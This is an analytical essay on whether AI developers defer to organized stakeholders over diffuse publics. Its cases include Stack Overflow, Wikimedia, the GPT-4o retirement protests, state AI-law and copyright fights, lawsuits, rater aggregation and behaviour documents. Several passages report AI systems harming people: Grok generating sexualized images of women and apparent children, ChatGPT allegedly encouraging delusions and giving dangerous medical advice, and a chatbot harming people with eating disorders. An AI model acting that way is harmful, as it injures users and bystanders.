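Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Some users tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest, but Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended accounts. The users had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text with credit and can't be withdrawn. OpenAI promised to credit Stack Overflow's community, but the contributors received no money.

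The site's volunteer moderators had done better the year before, in a dispute over AI-generated answers. The company had told them to stop removing most posts they suspected a chatbot had written. Many went on strike in June 2023, chose representatives to negotiate, and agreed on a new policy with the company that August. They could withhold work that the site needed every day, whereas users who deleted old answers were trying to withdraw work they had already contributed.

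### Wikimedia's paid service

Wikipedia's editors also write for free, but a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the site. It sells fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's text and data through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners.

Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its articles with credit and on the same terms, so these companies pay for convenience, not permission. The foundation can't threaten to withhold the text, which limits what it can charge. In the year to June 2024, Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2 percent of the foundation's revenue.

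This money helps maintain the site, and none of it goes to editors as pay. AI developers add to the cost of running it. In April 2025, the foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting data. Most editors would presumably rather have a working encyclopedia than a few cents each, so spending the money on servers is much closer to what they would choose than paying it to shareholders.

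Being a nonprofit doesn't remove the principal-agent problem, since managers may still want a bigger budget or projects that editors dislike. But editors can see more than Reddit's users can, because the foundation publishes Enterprise's total revenue. Editors also help choose some of the foundation's trustees. They can object effectively too, as in June 2025, when the foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries within days of their outcry.

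Editors can also leave and take their work with them, because the licence lets them copy the whole encyclopedia to another site. Many of the Spanish Wikipedia's volunteers did this in 2002, after a suggestion that the site might carry advertising. Wikipedia has never introduced advertising, partly because of that departure. Leaving would be harder now, since a copy would start without Wikipedia's name, readers or search ranking.

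## When unorganized publics prevail

Five disputes from 2025 and 2026 are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that AI developers defer to organized stakeholders and override diffuse ones, provided that nobody with a staff and a budget was acting on the public's behalf. Wikipedia's editors can leave and take a copy of everything they wrote. Chatbot users can only cancel their subscriptions, and voters can only turn against a politician, but neither group needs an organization to do so.

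### GPT-4o and the customers who wanted it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users relied on GPT-4o for their work, and others regarded it as a friend. They protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

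The protesters were few and had no organization at that point. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective demand for rights, but found only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together.

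A few hundred people on X can't do much harm to a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI was probably more concerned about monthly subscribers, who could cancel. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The concession was also easy to make because the model already existed.

The second protest was larger and probably better organized than the first, but it failed. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. About 11 percent of the posts that Wu could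 classify dealt with collective action, such as circulating petitions.

The most likely reason is that fewer customers would have left. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Only paying customers had that option, so the figure makes the group look smaller than it was, but most people had clearly moved on. OpenAI had also made the newer models warmer in response to the August complaints, which satisfied most of the people who had objected.

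OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that businesses using the model through the API kept some access. Wu notes that they soon lost the later version that ChatGPT had used and could set their software to use only a version from November 2024.

This is the clearest win in the five disputes by a diffuse group that nobody represented. It fits the rival explanation that customer demand drives concessions. But the users got no promise about how long the model would remain available, so they had nothing to enforce six months later.

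### Voters and the moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) documents that OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the federal government that spring, in submissions to the White House, to override state AI rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, even though Wilson's typology would suggest weak opposition, because the benefits would have gone to a few companies and the people whom state laws protect were scattered.

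The opposition was well organized, however. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed another. They were defending their own power to make and enforce laws. Child-safety groups and unions also lobbied against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed removing the moratorium, represents Tennessee, where the music industry had backed a 2024 law against imitating singers' voices with AI.

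The vote also makes the opposition look more uniform than it was. Two days earlier Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, Cruz voted to remove it too.

Voters probably still influenced the result, since governors, attorneys general and senators all have to win elections, and fighting technology companies over child safety is popular in both parties. The alliance resembles Trumbull's legitimacy coalitions, in which officials and parts of industry take up a cause that the public finds fair. Nobody can say whether the senators would have acted on public opinion alone, because others in the alliance also backed the cause.

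Supporters of the moratorium soon tried other routes. Three weeks after the vote, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Voters can stop a bill that gets enough attention, but few will follow policy made in less visible ways, such as through the terms of a broadband grant.

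### The British consultation on copyright

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on its preferred option, which was to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It had received more than 11,500 responses by the deadline of 25 February 2025. Of the roughly 10,000 people and organizations that used the online form, 88 percent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and only 3 percent supported the government's preference. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option.

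Most of the respondents were writing for themselves, but they had a lot of help. The Society of Authors, the Musicians' Union and other bodies urged their members to respond. On the closing day, newspapers across the country carried the same "Make It Fair" message on their covers, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. Respondents only had to fill in a form, and Olson conceded that people will make such small efforts without a special incentive. The trade bodies and publishers paid for the expensive parts of the campaign.

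The 88 percent also got less than they had asked for. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led a series of votes to make developers disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons rejected each version, and the law that passed in June 2025 required only that the government report on the subject within nine months. The March 2026 announcement left existing copyright law in place and gave creators no new right to payment or disclosure. Opponents of the exception had blocked a change that required a new law, and blocking a law is usually easier than getting one passed.

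### Sexualized images and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people in the photographs had no connection with one another, and many probably never learned what had happened.

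Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the image feature to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned the abuse into a premium service. Less than a week later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

A European ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. So people who had never organized got both a product change and a law. But child-protection charities had campaigned on the subject for years, and European lawmakers were able to add the ban to a bill already before them, the Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act.

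Companies had wanted those amendments because the same law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The scandal over Grok's pictures helped the women in them, but industry lobbying succeeded against job applicants, who are just as unorganized. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects seldom finds out why, and a rejection letter doesn't shock anyone who sees it.

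The United States had acted earlier on such images, with more visible help from organizations. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces the act to long advocacy by public-interest groups and survivors of deepfake harassment.

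### Attorneys general and the families suing OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. About a month later the company introduced parental controls. One family can therefore get a developer to change its product if their story is terrible enough, but most people harmed by a chatbot won't have the money, evidence or press coverage to do the same.

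A state attorney general can sue on behalf of an unorganized public. The office doesn't have to find a willing plaintiff or persuade a judge to certify a class. Free riding isn't a problem either, because taxpayers fund the office whether or not they care about chatbots.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

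These cases are too recent to count as victories, but an earlier intervention did produce a concession. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its corporate restructuring, and in October 2025 they obtained commitments in return. One was that a safety committee could halt a model's release. The two officials had much more leverage than any group of parents because they could delay something OpenAI badly wanted.

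Attorneys general have political reasons for taking such cases, since voters elect most of them and many later run for governor. They are likely to prefer a case about a teenager's death to one about translators' falling incomes, even if the second affects more people. A public that depends on them therefore gets help only with the harms they choose to pursue.

Companies may also concede before a court rules. Pi and colleagues describe how Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, restricted minors' access to chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, while the families' lawsuits were still pending. Public-interest groups had coordinated those lawsuits to highlight what the cases had in common.

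The families and the #keep4o protesters also wanted opposite things. Raine had been using GPT-4o, and several of the other private suits concern the same model. When OpenAI retired it, the company disappointed one unorganized group and removed a product that another blamed for a death. A developer that wants to follow "the public" would have to choose between such groups.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

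The White House asked for suggestions on its AI Action Plan in February 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. That is about as many as the British government received, but there is much less evidence that they changed anything.

Carvão and colleagues at Harvard read 45 of the submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the full set. The model sorted respondents by type and assigned each up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". Its labels matched GPT-4 Turbo's about 99 percent of the time for respondent type and about 85 percent for outlook. Of the comments the researchers kept, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 came from smaller ones or their investors, and the other 9,318 went into a category called civil society.

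The analysis found that companies mostly wanted light regulation, federal rules in place of state ones, and investment in infrastructure. Civil society was more concerned with accountability, discrimination and the use of copyrighted work. But the civil society category includes universities, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase as well as individuals, so the results are weak evidence of what unorganized people wanted.

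The researchers also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of their examples began, "AI has no place in the future of America." The opinion is fairly clear, even if an official couldn't do much with it. People without a policy department are more likely to write such comments, so a filter for "actionable" input will tend to remove the public's comments more often than a trade association's.

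The Harvard paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the final plan with comments from about 755 organizations. The table combines IAPP's findings with those of Carvão and colleagues.

| Request | Main supporters | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules in place of state AI laws | Technology companies and their investors | Possible loss of some federal funds for states with burdensome rules |
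| More data centres and electricity | Many organizations, especially large technology companies | Support for both, with faster permits |
| AI education and retraining | Universities and companies | New programmes for students and workers |
| Protection against training on copyrighted work | Most individuals and many organizations | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | Nothing |
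| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organizations | No general safeguards |

IAPP says nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised copyright, though it doesn't explain how it counted them. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the topics in the submissions and the plan. They conclude that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns and represents those of individuals less.

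The overlap between companies' comments and the plan doesn't prove that the comments shaped it. In January 2025, before anyone had commented, President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so the administration may already have agreed with the companies. It also emphasized ideas that few organizations had asked for, such as keeping "woke AI" out of government. Even well-organized groups failed to get some of what they wanted. Companies and nonprofits had asked for a privacy law, and OpenAI and Google had wanted support for treating training on copyrighted material as fair use, which the plan doesn't mention.

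If IAPP is right about copyright, the people who wrote to the White House were unusually united, and it didn't help them. Their case doesn't fit a common explanation for individuals' lack of influence, which is that they write about too many different things. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on American regulations, did find that individuals spread their concerns across every topic, while 63 percent of industry's concerns were economic and 67 percent of law firms' were legal or constitutional. Nearly one in ten of the individuals' comments was technical, so they weren't necessarily poor.

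The British respondents could oppose their government more effectively because it had proposed a particular change, needed Parliament to pass it, and had to defend it against newspapers and members of the House of Lords. The American plan needed no vote, and officials could leave copyright out of it without having to answer anyone.

Other governments have also done little with comments on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied earlier consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments. None of the three governments publicized its consultation widely, and the researchers found little sign that officials responded to the comments. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments, so the imbalance there came mainly from which commenters officials answered.

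### Whose preferences government follows

Political scientists have argued about the same imbalance on a much larger scale. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed it. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

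| Whose support | Effect when measured alone | Effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each number is the estimated increase in the chance of a policy change as support rises from its lowest level to its highest. After accounting for the other two groups, the effect of middle-income support is too small to distinguish from zero, although it looks large when measured alone. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

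The right-hand column is hard to estimate because the two income groups usually want the same things, and only their disagreements can reveal whom the government follows. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of the 185 proposals where they disagreed, a slight advantage that is far from the domination many newspaper reports of the original study described. Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the original study's statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens.

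Gilens replies that getting what you want because richer people want it too is coincidence, not influence. The distinction is reasonable, but it matters less to someone who cares about the outcome than to someone studying democracy. Coincidence may also explain some of the wins in AI policy. Parents at every income level object to fake nude pictures of their children, so a government that listened only to the affluent would probably have banned such pictures too.

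The finding about interest groups is more relevant to the organization hypothesis, and these critics mostly don't dispute it. Business groups had a larger effect (0.43) than mass-membership groups such as unions and the retirement organization AARP (0.24). Gilens and Page attribute the difference partly to the greater number of business groups. Ordinary people therefore seem to gain some influence from having an organization act for them, though less than companies do. The study can't show how those people would have fared without one, and it covers decisions by an elected government, not by companies.

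### Contested and abandoned AI systems

Researchers have only begun to compare such disputes over AI. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system, most of them against the governments and companies that used it. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' organizations and sometimes regulators. The institutions usually resisted, for example by denying responsibility or claiming that the system was a trade secret.

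Some poorly organized groups won quickly. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed for their students. Students protested, and the government restored the teachers' grades four days after releasing the results. Pi and colleagues identify three other disputes that ended within a year, including one over a chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. In all four, the harm was obvious, and one institution was clearly responsible and had an alternative it could easily adopt.

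Well-organized challengers sometimes lost. Google employees campaigned against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, but the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services. A 2023 open letter with many famous signatories called for a pause in training the most powerful models, but it didn't lead to a pause. In these cases the harm was still mostly in the future, and the demand threatened something central to the business. That is a problem for the organization hypothesis, since how much the company would have had to give up seems to have mattered more than who asked. But Pi and colleagues looked for disputes that had attracted attention. A group too scattered to complain in public wouldn't appear among their 43 disputes, so the study probably overstates how well unorganized people do.

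In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organizations abandon AI systems. They found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Feedback from outsiders or employees contributed to about half of the decisions to abandon them. This feedback included angry posts by users as well as criticism from advocacy groups and journalists, so the figure doesn't separate scattered people from organized ones. The 91 systems made up about 4 percent of the database's 2,109 entries, so even a publicly documented controversy rarely ended with the developer dropping the system.

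They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Technical difficulties contributed to 14 of these 17 cases, and feedback to eight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that outsiders have less influence before a system is released. In the incident database, by contrast, 85 percent of the abandoned systems were already in use, and some of the harm had usually happened by the time they were abandoned.

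Abandonment isn't always permanent, either. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued over a formula that had cut their support, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace it, which the state still hadn't fully done by 2026. Those plaintiffs at least had lawyers who could go back to court, while residents who object to a system in one city seldom have anyone who can oppose it in the next.

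## How outside interests get written into model behaviour

Developers rarely abandon a system under outside pressure, but they often change what it does. A model's answers depend on its training, the filters that check requests and responses, and the system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation. Outsiders can influence these through courts, legislation and the settings that customers control. They can also rate answers for the developer, or persuade it to change the document that describes how its model should behave.

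### The lyrics case

In October 2023 the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic over at least 500 songs. They alleged that the company had trained Claude on their lyrics without permission and that Claude would reproduce the lyrics on request. They asked the court to order Anthropic, before any trial, to keep the lyrics out of Claude's answers and to stop training on them.

Anthropic and the publishers settled the dispute over the model's answers in an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic had to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models and products. It could change the safeguards as long as they didn't become materially less effective. If a model still reproduced lyrics, the publishers could notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic then had to investigate and either say how and when it would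 fix the problem or explain why it wouldn't.

This required little of Anthropic, since the safeguards already existed, and it admitted no wrongdoing. But the publishers got a complaints procedure that a judge could enforce, which SAG-AFTRA's joint statement with OpenAI about Sora lacked. The procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit. A ban on training would have been a much greater burden on Anthropic, and in March 2025 Lee refused to order one, partly because the publishers hadn't shown that they would suffer harm that money couldn't repair later.

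The rest of the case is about whether Anthropic owes damages. In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic answered that training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers replied in August that this claim defeats the fair use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

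Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing that autumn and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The publishers want $3 billion in a newer suit over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed their claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but let them amend the complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Sony Music and Warner Chappell have also sued Anthropic over lyrics and sheet music (Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*).

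Only people with a legal claim and the money for years of litigation can change a model this way. Others may still benefit. For example, a songwriter without a publisher gains if Anthropic's filter blocks lyrics in general, but has no right to use the complaints procedure if the filter fails.

### Laws

A law can protect people who have never heard of the dispute, as the European ban on nudification apps does. An individual can support such a law with only a vote or a letter, but getting a particular clause into it usually takes paid staff or a politician who wants the credit.

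California passed a law in October 2025 about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Companies that run them must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Children can't vote or hire lobbyists, but bereaved parents had campaigned for the law, and few legislators wanted to oppose them.

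Copyright owners have used regulation too. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to take measures to prevent their models from reproducing protected works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

A law can also affect a model through the developer's behaviour document. OpenAI's Model Spec contains root rules, which no customer can switch off. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 revision describes the purpose of these rules with more emphasis on preventing the model from exposing private information or violating applicable laws, and less on preventing physical harm. Under a rule against violating applicable laws, a legislature can change what the model should refuse even if OpenAI never edits the Spec.

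### Customers' settings

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of businesses that build products on its models, and those of ordinary users. Guidelines come last, and the model can drop one if the context implies the user wouldn't want it. The October 2026 version keeps this ranking. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules in this version are defaults that customers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

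Businesses can change a model's behaviour by paying for access and writing a few paragraphs of instructions, and users can change it by typing a sentence, often for free. Neither group has to organize, which counts against the hypothesis that developers defer to organized stakeholders and override diffuse ones. Users are a diffuse group, yet they have more day-to-day control over a chatbot's answers than any trade association. But each user controls only their own conversations, and other people affected by those conversations have no such control.

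Two examples in the October 2025 text show the difference this makes. If a user wants a roommate advertisement that says "no white people", the model should leave that out, because a root rule forbids demeaning people for their race, religion, disability or similar characteristics. If the user wants "no parents", the model should write it, because the rule against gratuitous abuse of other people is only a default, which a user can override with an explicit instruction.

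The principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to be a root rule, but the latest revision also lets users override it. Those side effects may fall on people other than the user. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The largest customers can ask a developer to change the model itself, not just its settings. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to change its model, and everyone else may get the changed version.

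### Whose ratings count

Raters have a different kind of influence, because their choices help determine how a model answers everyone. Rating is their job, so they don't pay for this influence, but they can't apply as representatives of a group. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models. All five companies aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful models. The documents often left unclear who had chosen these goals, and contained little about how the companies select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the results.

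The groups of people who rate a model's answers can be small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. Any two of them agreed on the better answer about 73 percent of the time, so the company had to combine their conflicting ratings into one set of scores.

The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

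P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the difference comes out at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. Call the strength of that penalty β. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the ideal result of this training is

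(chance of A) / (chance of B) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β).

| Penalty (β) | How often the trained model gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the model nearly always gives the answer that 70 percent of raters prefer. If the public is evenly divided and the raters happen to lean one way, half the public will almost never get the answer it prefers.

The rating method also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 raters find a joke about a small religion slightly funnier than a bland alternative, and ten members of that religion find it deeply insulting. The joke gets the higher score. Olson found the reverse in lobbying, where a few people with a lot at stake tend to beat a large group whose members each have little at stake. A small group that cares intensely therefore has more influence through a lawyer than through ratings.

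In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine language models, all now long obsolete, with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. Training on human feedback had moved models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One OpenAI model expressed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden, a level no large group of Americans shared.

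A more recent test measured how slanted models' answers seem to people. In 2025 the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, they seemed less slanted. This is good evidence about how the answers come across, but an accurate answer can also strike people as slanted.

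That November, Anthropic published a test that gave models the same request from opposing political sides and compared the quality of the two answers. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides evenly in 95 percent of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model as the main grader, so the result for Claude warrants some caution. A model can be even-handed between the two American parties and still poorly represent old people, religious people or people in other countries.

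None of these studies can separate the slant that comes from raters from the slant that comes from pretraining text or the company's own instructions. Raters probably matter less than they did, because Chalkidis finds that developers rely increasingly on answers and judgments produced by other models. Those models apply the company's written principles, so influence passes from the raters to the people who write them.

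### What the behaviour documents protect

The company decides what its behaviour document says. Outsiders can easily comment, and in October 2026 OpenAI asked members of the public where they disagreed with the new Spec, but the company has no duty to act on the replies. More formal ways of consulting the public exist, but they still need the company's agreement.

The version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints that Claude must never violate, and treats almost everything else as a consideration for Claude to weigh. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap.

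| Group | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners | Firm rule to respect creators and their intellectual property | A consideration to weigh |
| Children | Firm rule against child abuse, including sexual images | Firm rule against sexual abuse material, with other risks weighed |
| Bystanders | Firm rules on private information and hateful content, and a default against other abuse | Considerations to weigh, including privacy and harm to third parties |
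| Society at large | Firm rules on weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and eroding civic participation | Firm rules on mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and illegitimate seizures of power, with other harms weighed |

OpenAI's copyright rule fits the hypothesis well. Its two worked examples are a request for a song's full lyrics and a request to get around a news site's paywall. Music publishers and news companies are among the best-organized copyright owners, and both have sued AI developers. The rule has no example about an illustrator's style or a translator's drafts.

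Anthropic has faced at least as much pressure from copyright owners, yet its constitution gives them less protection. Under it, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, while recognizing that analysis, short quotations and parody are usually legitimate. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison compared the system prompt that Anthropic had published for Claude 4 with a leaked version. The leaked version included web search instructions, missing from the published one, that forbade Claude to reproduce song lyrics in any form. Someone who read only the constitution would therefore underestimate how much protection music publishers have.

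Children are the clearest exception to the hypothesis, since both companies protect them with a rule that no customer can change. Criminal law probably explains much of this, because making sexual images of children is a serious crime almost everywhere. Hardly any legitimate customer wants such images either, so a developer loses little business by banning them.

The protection of private individuals is harder to explain that way. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should give out a mayor's office number but not a personal one, and should refuse to collect the home addresses of a company's employees, even if they are available online. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar example from the new version, in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant. When she later has it draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal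 the pregnancy. Anthropic's published system prompt of July 2024 instructed Claude to act as if it couldn't recognize faces, which protected anyone a stranger had photographed. None of these people had a lobby, although privacy law gives companies a further reason to be careful.

The future victims of a biological weapon also have no organization, and both documents protect them with their firmest rules. These rules also cost the developer little revenue, while a single failure could ruin the company. The hateful content rule is a more mixed case. Few members of the very large groups it covers belong to any campaign, but OpenAI's list of those groups, which does not include parents, resembles the categories in anti-discrimination law that organized movements fought for over decades.

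Both companies protect outsiders much less when doing so would make the product less useful. Neither document contains a rule that the model should turn down work because a freelancer might otherwise have been paid for it. This is roughly what one would expect if the companies care more about how much they lose by making a concession than about who wants it.

Protections that nobody campaigns for can also disappear easily. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. But the revision did add five core values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and one of them, "care", includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

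A model may also fail to follow a protection that its developer has written down. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between what developers promise in their documents and what their models do. The music publishers can check whether Claude reproduces lyrics and complain to a judge if it does, while a person whose address a chatbot reveals may never find out.

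### Developers' convictions or outside pressure

People who want to influence AI values disagree about where to direct their efforts. Some expect markets and regulation to matter most. They argue that companies that ignore their customers lose them to competitors, and companies that ignore the law are penalized, so a chief executive's personal morality should make little difference in the long run. On this view, campaigners should work on laws and market structure.

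OpenAI's documents partly support this side. The October 2025 Spec lists, among its three main goals, protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. It gives business customers wide freedom on the theory that businesses that restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. It also mentions that many users had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica for adults.

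The other side replies that competition between AI developers is weak. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and they may grow rich enough to influence the laws that are supposed to constrain them. A government could also take over development and end competition. The differences between OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution support this side. The two companies sell similar products under the same laws, so their documents should be more alike if outside pressure decided everything.

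Anthropic has also accepted a large commercial risk on principle. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Consumer demand may have offset some of the loss, since Claude's app quickly rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. But a company guided only by expected profit would probably not have taken the risk.

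OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to accept or refuse instructions according to its own idea of the public good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry about a company with so many users. This approach also lets customers' wishes decide most questions that the root rules leave open, so OpenAI's philosophy and market pressure both favour deferring to customers.

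Bystanders have little influence over how a model behaves. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix's example is software that predicts crime from past arrests. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. They aren't its customers, so competition between vendors won't help them, and a well-meaning developer may not know what they want. Regulation could help, but only if someone persuades a legislature to act.

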